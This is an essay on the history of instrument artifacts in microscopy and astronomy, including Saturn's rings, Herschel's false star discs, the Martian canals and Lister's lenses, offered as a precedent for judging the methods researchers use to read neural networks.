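# Instrument artifacts in microscopy and astronomy as a precedent for interpreting neural networks

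## What is an instrument artifact, and what is the instrument when a neural network is read?

An instrument artifact is a feature of a result that comes from the instrument, the preparation of the specimen or the later analysis, and that an observer mistakes for part of the object. Suppose a botanist looks at a leaf through a microscope and sees a thin dark line across it. If the line is a hair that has fallen into the eyepiece, she will see it every time she looks, and so will a colleague who takes her seat. She finds out that the line isn't part of the leaf when she slides the leaf sideways and the line doesn't move.

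Microscopists and astronomers have dealt with instrument artifacts since the seventeenth century. Lenses put coloured fringes around objects, chemicals altered cells before anyone saw them, and observers' eyes joined faint spots into lines. They developed checks for telling object from artifact, some of which failed. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, now have a similar problem. They use procedures, called reading methods here, to turn the numbers inside a network into claims about what it contains, and these methods can introduce artifacts of their own. How much the older checks can help depends partly on what corresponds to the microscope when a network is read, which is less obvious than it is for a leaf.

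### Being made is not the fault

Scientists often use the word "artifact", but it had no standard definition in the philosophy of science when Talia Dan-Cohen, an anthropologist at Washington University in St. Louis, looked for one. She had watched two synthetic biologists at Princeton struggle for months to convince reviewers that their main finding was a real result. According to WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, she asked the university's philosophy of science reading group for the standard account of artifacts and learned that there wasn't one. She and the philosopher Carl Craver then wrote their own, "Experimental Artefacts" (2021).

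The causal half of their definition is that an experiment sets up a chain of causes from the thing under study to the data, and an artifact arises when a deviant process enters that chain. The pragmatic half is that the right chain depends on the researcher's question. Their example is a kidney sonogram, where kidney stones scatter sound in a way that puts sparkles on the screen. An anatomist has to discount the sparkles, since nothing in the kidney sparkles, while a doctor using the same machine and picture to look for stones wants to see them.

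In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology*, Marcel Weber distinguishes reliable data, which represent the object correctly, from artifacts, which represent it incorrectly. An artifact can't be defined simply as whatever the procedure made because, as Weber points out, procedures make all data. A dye makes the colour of a stained cell nucleus, for example, but the nucleus is still real. Weber concedes that philosophers have not said much about what correct representation means here.

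Psychology has an even plainer case of manufactured data. In 1988 Fritz Strack and colleagues had people hold a pen in their teeth (which contracts the muscles of a smile), in their lips, or in their weaker hand, and rate how funny cartoons were. The teeth group found them slightly funnier. Nobody holds a pen like that in ordinary life, but Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, doesn't consider that a problem. The ratings can support a conclusion about smiling and mood if the pen moved the intended muscles, the ratings measured the emotion, and nothing else interfered. On her account, an artifact is the conclusion someone draws without knowing that one of these assumptions is false.

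This places the fault in the inference, which fits neural networks fairly well. A researcher who has a network's files can read every number in it exactly, so this step adds no distortion of the kind a dirty lens would. Most errors arise later, when someone draws a conclusion from the numbers.

Repetition does not help much either. Weber distinguishes replicable data, which come out the same when someone repeats the procedure, from reliable data, which are right about the object. Psychologists often say "reliable" when they mean repeatable, as Feest notes, and in that sense an instrument can be reliable even if nobody knows what it measures. The hair in the eyepiece replicates perfectly. The mesosome, a structure that electron microscopists saw in bacteria, also replicated for years, although their own sample preparation had produced it. Replication is even easier with neural networks, since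 feeding the same input to the same network gives nearly the same numbers each time, but this is little evidence that a given reading of those numbers is right.

### Words for the inside of a network

A neural network is a great deal of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. In a common design, each unit takes the numbers that the previous layer put out, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative:

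*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The *x*'s are the incoming numbers, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a fixed offset. The result *a* is the unit's *activation*, its value when the network processes a particular input. The weights start out random, with the starting point fixed by a number called the *seed*. Training then adjusts them a little at a time, over very many examples, to bring the network's answers closer to the right ones. This gives the engineers a network that does its job, but no description of how it does it.

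An imaginary network sorts photographs into cars and boats. One of its layers has three units, though real layers often have thousands. A photograph of a car produces the activations (4, 2, 0) in this layer, and a photograph of a boat produces (0, 1, 3). A *feature* is a pattern of activations that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. In this example, the pattern for "wheel" is the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0). Researchers can measure how strongly a photograph shows it by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. This gives 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.4 for the car and 0.6 for the boat.

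One way to find that direction is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the activations. Researchers label a few thousand photographs "wheel" or "no wheel", and the probe learns which weighted sum of the three numbers best separates the two groups. If it also does well on new photographs, the layer contains information about wheels in a form the probe can use, though the network itself may not use it.

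A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. It might rewrite the car's (4, 2, 0) as 4.4 times (0.8, 0.6, 0) plus 0.8 times (0.6, −0.8, 0). A person then has to work out what each feature means, for example that one means "wheel", by looking through the photographs in which it is strong. The list usually has many more features than the first network has units, because many researchers now suspect that networks store features "in superposition", as almost perpendicular directions spread over many units. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace how this idea displaced an earlier hope that each unit would stand for one thing.

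A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that carry out one computation, such as a "wheel" feature and a "window" feature that feed into a "car" feature through their weights.

The two remaining terms name ways of interfering with the network. In *patching*, a researcher runs the network on the boat photograph but overwrites some of its activations with the car's, so that the layer holds (4, 2, 3) instead of (0, 1, 3), and checks whether the answer changes to "car". In *steering*, she adds a multiple of the feature's own pattern. Adding five times the wheel direction turns (0, 1, 3) into (4, 4, 3), which perhaps no photograph would produce. Biologists often create new effects by manipulating local conditions, and Keyser (2019), in *Artifacts and Artefacts*, proposes a category for these effects, which he thinks are neither natural objects nor errors. A steered network seems to belong in this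 category because it is useful to the experimenter but does not occur naturally.

Williams and colleagues observe that researchers use the word "feature" both for a pattern inside the network and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the pattern the *vehicle* of a representation and the property its *content*. Confusing the two can mislead, because "the network has a wheel feature" sounds like a statement about wheels, when the evidence for it may concern three numbers. From here on, "feature" means the pattern inside the network.

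### From the world to a sentence about it

The training data, the network and the reading method all stand between the world and a usable sentence. Each can introduce an error, as the example of the cars and boats shows.

- From the world to the training data: people photograph cars on roads and boats on water. The collection therefore ties cars to tarmac far more tightly than the world does, where boats also sit on trailers and cars on ferries.
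- From the training data to the network: training settles on whatever lowers the error. A direction that tracks dark round shapes above tarmac may do as well as one that tracks wheels, and a run from another seed may end up with a different direction altogether.
- From the network to the reading method: a probe undergoes training of its own, so it can learn to assemble "wheel" out of raw ingredients that the network never put together. A sparse autoencoder depends on settings that the experimenter picks, and Williams and colleagues describe the known complication of *feature splitting*, in which different settings yield more or fewer features, coarser or finer, with no principled way to choose between them.
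- From the reading method to the description: a researcher looks at the twenty photographs with the highest scores, sees twenty wheels and writes down "wheel". Portholes begin at number fifty.

Whether any of these counts as an artifact depends on the question, as with the kidney. If the question is what the network contains, the network is the specimen, and its use of tarmac as a sign of cars is a valid finding about it. Only the reading method and the description can then produce artifacts. If the question is about cars, the network is part of the instrument, along with the photographs it was trained on, and the tarmac is an artifact in the same way as the hair in the eyepiece. A reading can therefore be correct about the network but wrong about the world, and reading the network more carefully will not reveal the error.

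Williams and colleagues take the pragmatic side further and doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They point to biology, where an ecosystem, an organ and a cell are all legitimate levels of description, and the choice between them depends on the researcher's aim. On that view, feature splitting need not be a defect, because "wheel" may be the right level of detail for one purpose and "front wheel seen from the left" for another. This seems right, but the causal half of Craver and Dan-Cohen's definition still applies. If an autoencoder would have produced the same "wheel" feature from a network that contained no information about wheels, the feature is not a finding about the network, whatever the researcher's purpose.

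### Two microscopes

People who study neural networks have compared them to optical instruments for about a decade, and have used the comparison in both directions. Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher involved in much of the early work on looking inside image networks, once likened a network to a telescope. He said that it transforms data into a form people can see, and that the remarkable part is what they then learn about the stars. He added that viewers stop noticing a good telescope, that a scratch on the lens is highly visible, and that a better telescope makes the flaws of a worse one stand out. His point about scratches is optimistic, because microscopists quickly notice a hair in an eyepiece but took decades to recognize that the mesosome was an artifact.

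Evan Hubinger quotes this passage in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post that sets out Olah's thinking as Hubinger understood it. The post describes a proposal called *microscope AI*. Engineers would train a model to predict a large body of data, look inside it to see what it has learned, and let people act on that knowledge, instead of building a system that itself acts in the world. Olah contrasted Google Translate, which people use for its output, with an imaginary interface to all the knowledge of language implicit in Google Translate.

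The motive was safety, since a model that takes no actions avoids many of the dangers of one that does. But Olah ranked this last in importance among four ways that reading networks might help, and he agreed that such microscopes would probably lose to competing systems that act. Better image networks seemed to him to have clearer concepts than weaker ones. He expected that trend to continue up to roughly human ability, after which the concepts would stay clear but become alien. If he was right, this is a problem for microscope AI, which is most attractive where a network has learned something people do not yet know, because nobody can check such a reading against what they already believe.

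*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reversed the comparison, treating the reading methods as the microscope and the network as the tissue. The essay opens with Hooke's *Micrographia* and the discovery of cells, and asks whether the study of networks might be at a similar, if more modest, turning point. It follows the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. *Zoom In* offers three claims in the same spirit: that features are the fundamental units of networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear across different networks.

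Their most detailed case was a family of units in an image network called InceptionV1. Each unit responds to curves in one orientation, and the team gave seven reasons for thinking that these units are curve detectors. When they optimized an image to excite a unit as much as possible, the result was a curve. The photographs that excited it most contained curves. Curves they drew also excited it, while straight lines and sharp corners did not excite it strongly. When they rotated a picture, one unit's response gradually faded and its neighbour began to respond. The weights leading into the unit implemented a procedure for detecting curves, and later units for circles and spirals used its output in the expected way. Finally, they set the weights of a fresh copy by hand, following their explanation, and the copy behaved much like the original.

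This is a lot of evidence, and it is more varied than the evidence for most claims about a feature. Olah and colleagues still allowed that the units might occasionally respond to something else. They also reported less clear cases, such as a single unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A researcher who saw only its car photographs would have named it wrongly. The straight lines and sharp corners serve as a kind of blank input, but none of the seven tests applied the methods to a network that had never learned about curves to check what results they would give.

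### The checks

In 1981 the philosopher Ian Hacking asked whether we see through a microscope. His answer relied in particular on two checks. Microscopists interfere with the specimen and see the expected change, and they see the same thing with instruments that work on different physical principles. Allan Franklin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), finds this correct but incomplete. Sometimes only one kind of apparatus is available, and nobody can interfere with a distant galaxy, so he adds seven more strategies.

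Experimenters can check that the apparatus reproduces known results, as a new spectrometer should reproduce the lines of hydrogen. They can also check that it shows the artifacts they expect. Chemists who had to mix a sample with oil expected to see the oil's spectrum on top of the sample's, and gained confidence when they did. Experimenters can rule out rival explanations one at a time. They can ask whether any malfunction could plausibly produce the result, since a poor telescope may well put spots of light near Jupiter but is unlikely to make them obey Kepler's third law. They can also rely on a well-supported theory of the apparatus, or of the phenomenon itself, as when two experiments put the mass of the W boson, a subatomic particle, at about 81 and 80 GeV, close to the theoretical prediction of about 82.

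The seventh strategy is statistical, and it requires caution when a researcher has many features to check. In the 1960s, particle physicists accepted a bump in a graph as a new particle if chance would produce one that large in a given spot only 0.27% of the time. They tightened the limit to 0.0064% after noticing how many graphs they plotted each year. Under the 0.27% limit, a researcher who tests 10,000 meaningless features should expect about 27 to look meaningful.

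Franklin stresses that no strategy, and no fixed combination of strategies, guarantees a correct result. In *Confirmation and Artefact Asymmetry*, Thebault and Okasha (2026) use a probabilistic analysis to dispute the usual assumption that observations count as evidence only once someone has calibrated the apparatus and understands how it works. Their leading example is Galileo, who knew rather little about how his telescope worked. Methods for reading neural networks are arguably at a similar stage.

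Six checks, drawn from Franklin and Hacking though not always under their names, run through the history of microscopes and telescopes and come up again with networks:

- Varying the instrument: change the lens, the settings or the seed, and see whether the finding changes too.
- Test objects: try the instrument on a specimen whose structure someone already knows.
- Theory of the instrument: work out in advance which false appearances the instrument should produce.
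- Independent techniques: look again by a method that shares no source of error with the first, so that a shared false image would be, as Hacking argued, an absurd coincidence.
- Blank controls: run the whole procedure on something that lacks the structure, and see whether the structure turns up anyway. (Franklin has no separate entry for this, but ruling out rival explanations often calls for it.)
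- Intervention: change the object, and see whether the image changes as it should.

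## How did astronomers tell real objects from effects of the telescope?

Astronomers could use fewer of these checks than microscopists, because they could not move a planet or replace it with one of known shape. They could still change the telescope and ask other people to look. Disputes over Saturn, the stars and Mars show how well those two checks worked.

### Saturn's changing shapes

In July 1610 Galileo saw Saturn as three round bodies in a row, almost touching, with the middle one about three times the size of the others. Albert Van Helden (1970), in *The Study of Saturn's Rings, 1610-1675*, traces the confusion that followed. Jesuit mathematicians in Rome, with weaker telescopes, saw a single oblong body. Galileo had expected this, since his own weaker telescopes merged the three bodies into an olive shape. Then, late in 1612, the two small bodies disappeared, and he wondered whether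 they had been an illusion that his lenses created for him and everyone who had looked with him. They reappeared the next summer, as he had predicted, and by 1616 they looked more like a pair of handles.

In *Systema Saturnium* (1659), the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens sorted other people's drawings of Saturn into thirteen general shapes. He recalled that many people had thought the odder shapes were "adhering to the lenses rather than existing in the heavens", and answered that more observers had since seen them. This argument was weaker than he supposed, because many good observers had also seen Saturn as three separate bodies, a shape it never has.

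Huygens had a much better argument for a ring. He had found a moon that circled Saturn every sixteen days. The Earth turns faster than its Moon goes round it, and he assumed that Saturn also turned faster than its moon went round, so anything close to the planet should circle it in far less than sixteen days. In 1655 the "arms" on either side of Saturn looked the same night after night. Two separate bodies would have passed in front of the planet and behind it. Something that circles quickly without changing in appearance had to be the same all the way round.

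The ring also accounted for the slow changes, if it kept a fixed tilt while Saturn went round the Sun. A flat circle looks like an ellipse from an angle. If the line of sight makes an angle *B* with the plane of the ring, then

apparent width ÷ apparent length = sin *B*

When *B* is zero, the ring looks like a thin line, which astronomers couldn't see with early telescopes. Huygens made the ring 9 units wide and the globe 4, and at first tilted the ring about 23.5 degrees, like the Earth's equator. At its most open, the ring should then have looked like an ellipse about 9 × 0.40 = 3.6 units high, with the globe sticking out above and below it. Several astronomers objected that this didn't match what they saw. After new measurements in 1667 and 1668, Huygens raised the tilt to about 31 degrees. The true tilt was about 28 degrees, which makes the ellipse 4.2 units high, so the globe doesn't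 stick out.

Van Helden disputes the idea that a better telescope led Huygens to Saturn's ring. He notes that the ring was invisible when Huygens worked out his hypothesis, and thinks that Huygens's telescopes were probably no better than those of Eustachio Divini, a telescope maker in Rome. Divini had seen the planet's companions as round and detached in the years when Huygens saw them joined to it, and he reasoned that a telescope that separates two things must be better than one that merges them. He and the Jesuit Honoré Fabri, who wanted to defend a motionless Earth, proposed four satellites instead of a ring, two dark and two bright.

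The Accademia del Cimento, a scientific society in Florence, tested both proposals in 1660. Its members built a model of Saturn with a ring, lit it with four torches and looked at it from 235 feet through two telescopes. With the ring nearly edge-on, the better telescope showed a continuous streak of light on each side of the globe, while the worse one showed two detached balls. The Museo Galileo explains that the balls appeared because the outer parts of the ring remained visible when the parts nearest the planet did not. Divini had therefore drawn what he saw, but his rule for judging telescopes gave the wrong answer here.

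The academicians worried that they could make out the faint joins only because they knew the model's real shape. They brought in people who had never seen it up close, placed them 68 feet away, and had each of them draw it alone. Nearly all drew three bodies. One man with very sharp eyesight drew a band, and a few people drew strange shapes that didn't resemble the model. A second model, of Fabri's four satellites, could reproduce the three bodies and the solitary globe but never the handles.

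Tests in 1923 of Galileo's surviving lenses fit this explanation. The best lens could separate details about 10 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Saturn's ring appears only about 40 arcseconds across, so the ring and globe could easily blur into three blobs.

Huygens had predicted that Saturn's ring would vanish in July or August 1671. It vanished in late May and reappeared in August, which he had not foreseen. He then worked out that it would vanish again before the end of the year, and it did so in December. Better telescopes were by then revealing more detail, and in 1675 Jean-Dominique Cassini saw the dark gap that divides the ring in two.

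Huygens repeatedly reported an artifact of his own, a dark band across Saturn that he took for the edge of a thick ring. Nobody else could confirm the band, and Van Helden suspects that Huygens saw it because he believed in a thick ring. The French astronomer Adrien Auzout found that after hearing Saturn had a ring, he could hardly help seeing two dark points join into a line, especially when the air trembled. His warning about this effect was sensible, but he used it to dismiss a dark band that the telescope maker Giuseppe Campani had reported, and Campani later turned out to be right.

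### The false discs of stars

A star looks like a small round disc through a good telescope, much as a planet does. The planet's disc is real, but a star is so far away that its true disc is too small to see. The star's apparent disc comes from light spreading out as it passes through the telescope's opening.

Light from a star arrives as a series of almost flat waves, which the lens or mirror brings together at a focus. At the centre of the image, waves from every part of the opening arrive in step and reinforce one another. A little to one side, light from one edge of the opening has travelled slightly farther than light from the opposite edge, so the waves partly cancel and the image is dimmer. Farther out they cancel completely, and the observer sees a dark ring around the disc. This should happen at an angle of roughly λ/*D*, where λ is the wavelength of the light and *D* is the width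 of the opening. In 1835 George Airy worked out the exact figure for a round opening, which is 1.22 λ/*D* from the centre to the first dark ring. The angular diameter of the whole disc, in radians, is therefore

*θ* = 2.44 λ/*D*

In green light, with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, a telescope with a 10-centimetre opening spreads the image of a star into a disc 2.44 × 0.00000055 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0000134 radians wide, or about 2.8 arcseconds. A 20-centimetre opening halves that to 1.4 arcseconds. Jupiter's disc is usually more than 30 arcseconds wide, so the smaller opening softens its edge but barely changes its width. An astronomer who suspects that the telescope is producing a disc can therefore cover part of the opening and see whether the disc grows.

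William Herschel arrived at this test thirty years before Airy's formula. In 1804 he wanted to know whether a newly discovered moving point of light, later called Juno, had a real disc. *Experiments for Ascertaining How Far Telescopes Will Enable Us to Determine Very Small Angles* (1805) describes how he first found out how small a disc he could see. He measured pinheads and tiny globules of sealing-wax, silver and sulphur under a microscope, then set them on a post in his garden about 200 feet from the telescope, and later put some in a tree about 800 feet away. Since he knew each object's size and distance, he knew the angle it covered. On a good day he could see that a silver globule covering 0.17 arcseconds was round.

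Herschel then needed false discs from objects on the ground. Sunlight on an untarnished silver globule produced a bright spot that looked like a star, and two globules side by side imitated a double star. He kept the magnification the same, covered different parts of the mirror, and compared the size of the spot with that of white circles on a board.

| Part of the mirror open (distance across, in inches) | Apparent width of the false disc (inches on the board) |
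|---|---|
| All of it, 8.8 | 0.31 |
| Central 5 | 0.40 |
| Central 3 | 0.465 |
| Outer ring only, 6.5 to 8.8 | just under 0.18 |
| Inner ring only, 1.6 to 4 | 0.42 |

The board was 154 inches from his eye and the telescope magnified 522.7 times, so the first of these widths is about 0.8 arcseconds. Airy's formula gives 1.2 arcseconds for such a mirror, but it measures out to the dark ring. The light fades before that, so the eye sees a smaller disc. This also explains why brighter stars have larger false discs, and why Herschel once watched a haze shrink the disc of Arcturus until it vanished. The fading may also be why his discs grew less than the formula predicts, since a smaller opening also makes the disc fainter.

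Herschel considered another explanation, that covering part of the mirror made the image indistinct by reducing the light. The outer ring of the mirror ruled this out, because it reflected less than half the light yet gave the smallest disc.

He tried the test on two of his globules that looked like half-moons one day, because he couldn't tell whether the half-moons were real. The gap between them stayed exactly the same whether he used the inner or the outer part of the mirror, so he accepted them as real. The disc of the star Vega, however, changed with the opening, as a false disc should.

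Herschel never found out whether he had seen Juno's real disc. Juno was too faint for him to test it by covering part of the mirror, and he could not tell real discs from false ones below about a quarter of an arcsecond anyway. He compared it with globules he had been viewing through the same telescope and concluded that any real disc was at most 0.3 arcseconds wide. This was enough to show that Juno was far smaller than any planet then known.

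### The canals of Mars

In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli saw a network of fine straight lines on Mars. He called them *canali*, or channels, which became "canals" in English. For some years almost nobody else saw them, and then more and more observers did. The keenest was Percival Lowell, a wealthy American who built an observatory in Arizona. The preface to his *Mars* (1895) reports 917 drawings and sketches made between May 1894 and April 1895. Lowell was already saying in May 1894 that the lines were probably the work of intelligent beings.

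E. Walter Maunder, an astronomer at Greenwich, suggested in 1894 that the eye produced the lines seen on Mars by adding up details too small to see separately. Evans and Maunder tested this on schoolboys in *Experiments as to the Actuality of the "Canals" observed on Mars* (1903). The boys were mostly aged twelve to fourteen and knew nothing about Mars or the dispute, and nobody mentioned lines to them. About twenty at a time sat between 15 and 62 feet from a drawing of the planet, three to six inches across, and copied everything they were sure they could see.

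The first drawing had dark regions and six black dots, but no canals. Five of the six boys who sat about 35 feet away joined some of the dots with fine straight lines, in the same places as canals on the maps of Mars. None of the boys nearer to the drawing or farther from it did so. Four later experiments used another drawing without canals, in which Evans and Maunder had put winding, river-like marks and a scatter of small irregular ones. Leaving out seven boys whom they moved farther back for a second try, the results were:

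| Distance in feet (approximate) | Boys | Canals per boy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 17 | 8 | 3.25 |
| 19 | 5 | 3.20 |
| 23 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 25 | 3 | 5.00 |
| 28 | 8 | 2.63 |
| 33 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 37 | 11 | 1.27 |

The groups are small, but the pattern makes sense. The boys drew the most canals from slightly too far away to make out the small marks. From farther back, the marks had no visible effect on most of the boys, and canals largely disappeared from the drawings.

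The experimenters also tried drawings that should give a different result. Nineteen boys who copied a disc with large dark regions but no small marks drew no canals, so they were not adding lines out of habit. When a drawing contained real lines, ten out of eleven boys drew them without hesitation. Evans and Maunder thought this result especially important, because the eye can pick out a line much narrower than the smallest dot it can see. If Mars had lines like those on the maps, they argued, every observer would see them and there would be no controversy.

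Perhaps the most troubling result is that the boys generally agreed better about the canals than about the broad features that were really in the drawing. Three of them added the same short canal, which was not in the drawing and apparently not on Schiaparelli's maps either. Evans and Maunder named it "Allen's Canal" after one of the boys. Skill and experience, which usually count in an observer's favour, went with more false lines. The best draughtsmen generally drew the most canals, and boys who had practised saw canals more readily the next time, even from farther away.

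Believers in the canals had some good replies. A reviewer in the *Edinburgh Review* pointed out that Lowell's group had run many experiments to check that the details they recorded were within the limits of what they could detect. Different people had also worked independently from the drawings and produced much the same maps. Lowell stressed the steady air at his observatory, which could explain why astronomers elsewhere saw less. In 1905 his staff photographed Mars, and he held that the photographs showed canals, though the images were tiny and other people couldn't find the lines in them. The experiment also didn't fully account for Schiaparelli's report that canals sometimes appeared double, since only two of the boys' canals did. More generally, a classroom experiment could show that eyes can turn scattered marks into lines, but not that this had happened with Mars.

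Eugène Antoniadi had drawn canals on Mars himself. In September 1909 he observed the planet with the 83-centimetre telescope at Meudon, near Paris, on nights of unusually steady air, and saw irregular patches and shadings where he and others had drawn straight lines. He could see much finer detail than Schiaparelli had with a 22-centimetre telescope in 1877. Diffraction spreads the image of a star into a disc, which by Airy's formula is about 0.33 arcseconds wide in the Meudon telescope and about 1.3 in Schiaparelli's. Lowell was not persuaded. He believed that a smaller opening often gave a better view, because a wide telescope collects light through a wider column of unsteady air. The American spacecraft Mariner 4 avoided this problem by photographing Mars from close up in July 1965. Its pictures showed craters and no canals, but covered only about 1 per cent of the surface. Mariner 9 mapped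 the rest from orbit in 1971 and 1972.

### What a second telescope or a second observer adds

When a finding changes with the telescope, the telescope has contributed something to it, but the astronomer still has to decide which view to trust. Divini trusted the telescope that showed gaps, Lowell preferred a smaller opening, and each had a plausible reason. Herschel did not have this problem because he already knew how changing the opening would affect a false disc and a real one. He had learned this by testing globules of measured size, and he also knew the size below which the test did not work. The Florentine model did the same for Saturn by showing how a poor telescope changes the appearance of a ring. Evans and Maunder could predict roughly what an observer would see on Mars once the details became visible, and Antoniadi saw it six years later.

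Agreement among observers helps with mistakes that differ from person to person, such as a slip of the pencil, but much less with mistakes they all tend to make. The people who drew three bodies in Florence and the boys who drew canals in Greenwich worked separately and had no theory to defend, but they agreed because human eyes treat detail near the limit of vision in much the same way. Lowell and his assistants had the same kind of eyes, and at least Lowell expected to find canals. More drawings from Flagstaff would have made the maps more consistent without making them much more likely to be true.

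## How did microscopists learn what their lenses added to the image?

Microscopists could handle their specimens, but this didn't help much while the image was bad. Microscopes with more than one lens improved very little for about 150 years after the 1660s. In the chapter *Microscopes* (1983), Ian Hacking finds it amazing that anyone ever saw anything through them.

### Smears and coloured fringes

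Lens makers polished a lens by rubbing it more or less at random, which makes its surface part of a sphere. A spherical surface does not focus all the light from one point to a single point, a fault called *spherical aberration*. How much glass bends a ray depends on the sine of the angle at which the ray strikes it, and a sharp focus would need the sine to equal the angle itself, measured in radians. The two differ by only about 0.1 per cent at 5 degrees, but by nearly 5 per cent at 30 degrees. Rays through the edge of the lens therefore meet closer to it than rays through the middle, and a point on the specimen becomes a smear.

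*Chromatic aberration* arises because glass bends blue light more than red. A lens of ordinary crown glass that focuses red light at 10 millimetres focuses blue light at about 9.85 millimetres. The difference is roughly ten times the thickness of many animal cells, so a cell in sharp focus in red light appears under a blue blur. Both faults get worse with stronger lenses, where microscopists most needed help.

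In 1800, Xavier Bichat, a French anatomist who helped found the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. He used dissection and chemical tests to distinguish 21 tissues, which *The Living Elements* lists, including cartilage and hair. Hacking quotes his complaint that when people look at something obscure, "each sees in his own way and according as he is affected".

The lenses may not have been the only reason for this attitude. *The Body through the Lens* (Foland 2014), an Oxford thesis that includes re-enactments with microscopes of the period, finds that French clinicians saw little need for microscopy and that discoveries did not simply follow better instruments. Still, Bichat's decision was reasonable given the images he could have obtained, though he may have been wrong to expect that bad images would always make people disagree.

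### The globules

In 1823 the French zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards reported that all the tissues he had examined, whatever their origin, consisted of globules about 1/300 of a millimetre across. The result was attractive because it suggested that animals are built out of one kind of part. The uniformity could also have worried him, because muscle, nerve and skin have little in common and he had looked at all of them with the same sort of lens. Bracegirdle (1977), in *J. J. Lister and the Establishment of Histology*, attributes the globules entirely to that lens.

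Joseph Jackson Lister, a wine merchant who worked on microscopes in his spare time, did the most to provide a better microscope. By 1760, telescope makers had largely corrected coloured fringes by pairing a lens of crown glass with one of flint glass, which spreads the colours differently. Microscope lenses are much smaller and harder to correct. Even when makers corrected the colour, spherical aberration remained, and in 1824 the physicist Augustin Fresnel found that the newest colour-corrected microscopes were no better than the old ones at magnifications above 200.

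Lister discovered that a colour-corrected lens has two positions, one on each side, where spherical aberration is smallest. If the specimen is at one, the lens forms a sharp image at the other. He placed a second lens so that this image fell at one of the second lens's own two positions, and the second lens enlarged the image without blurring it.

In 1827 Lister and Thomas Hodgkin, a London physician, published descriptions of several tissues. They saw fibres in muscle where Milne-Edwards had seen globules, and they found no nucleus at the centre of red blood cells. Bracegirdle later examined a microscope that Lister had ordered in 1826. Its surviving objective (the lens nearest the specimen) has almost no spherical or chromatic aberration. Bracegirdle's photographs through it, printed at a magnification of 450, clearly show the stripes across muscle fibres.

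These photographs are good evidence about the lens but weaker evidence about what Hodgkin and Lister saw. They show modern stained specimens, while tissue in 1827 was unstained and had much less contrast. The surviving objective also does not follow Lister's two-lens plan. Bracegirdle assumes that the microscope once had a stronger objective, now lost, that did.

He also explains how a poor lens could produce globules. Early makers put a small opening behind the objective to block rays from its edge, where spherical aberration is worst. This reduced the blur from aberration but increased diffraction, which spread the light from each point over a wider disc. Herschel had found the same effect when he covered parts of his telescope mirror. On this account, the globules were diffraction effects.

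As with Divini's telescope, someone still had to decide which lens to trust. *A capital Scot* (2016), an article on the zoologist Robert Grant, points out that Hodgkin and Lister appealed to the accuracy of their microscope. They had some justification, because anybody could see that Lister's lenses removed coloured fringes and smears from images of objects whose real appearance nobody disputed.

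Hacking writes that people were still seriously debating whether such globules were artifacts in the 1860s, but he gives no source for the date. Other historians' accounts suggest that the debate ended earlier, at least over Milne-Edwards's version. Bracegirdle writes that Milne-Edwards changed his conclusions shortly after publishing them. By 1837, a physiology textbook by John Fletcher was citing Hodgkin and Lister as an authority. According to Dröscher's *Of atoms, bricks and cells* (2026), the anatomist August Mayer, who called the globules "elementary atoms" in 1827, was one of the last to use such language.

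The theory that all tissue consists of equal globules had therefore probably lost most of its support by about 1840, when the cell theory was spreading. Arguments about other small grains lasted longer. In 1853 John Hughes Bennett, who taught medical microscopy in Edinburgh, was still describing "histological molecules", particles smaller than cells. Hacking may have had these later disputes in mind. The usual explanation, that bad lenses produced imaginary globules, is also less secure than it sounds. In *Reconstructing the History of the Globule Hypothesis*, Wilk attributed it only to "some historians of science" and set out to check it.

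### Test objects

Schickore (2007), in *The microscope and the eye*, argues that conflicting results very often drove microscopists to study their own instruments. Among other things, they wanted a way to judge a lens before using it on something unknown. *Test Objects in Victorian Microscopy* (2026) describes how Charles Goring, a physician, and Andrew Pritchard, an optician, borrowed the use of test objects from astronomy. Herschel seems to have introduced the term "test object" in 1800, when he was comparing telescopes. In 1827 Goring published descriptions of objects for testing microscopes.

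Microscopists at first tested their lenses on hairs and insect scales, and later on diatoms, which are single-celled algae with glassy shells. The scales and shells are covered with fine, regular marks, and a lens passed the test if it showed the marks on a difficult specimen. In 1844 a Mr Sollitt brought to London a diatom with about 60,000 lines to the inch, or one every 0.42 micrometres (a micrometre, µm, is a thousandth of a millimetre). He used a French objective to show the lines to Andrew Ross, a well-known maker. Ross could not make them visible with a stronger objective he had just finished.

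Testing lenses on diatom shells was circular. Herschel had measured his globules beforehand, but nobody could measure the marks on a diatom without a microscope. Microscopists judged a lens by whether it showed the marks that were really on the shell, but they relied on lenses they already considered good to learn what those marks were.

Microscope makers adjusted their lenses until the markings on the scale of the springtail *Podura* looked crisp, but they could see those markings only through a microscope. Through a good objective, the markings look like rows of exclamation marks without the dots. Around 1870 the English microscopist George Royston-Pigott announced that these marks were false and that the scale really consisted of beads. He thought the best lenses still had some spherical aberration, and he had built a device to remove it. His opponents could reply that his device had produced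 the beads. More observations couldn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which lens to look through.

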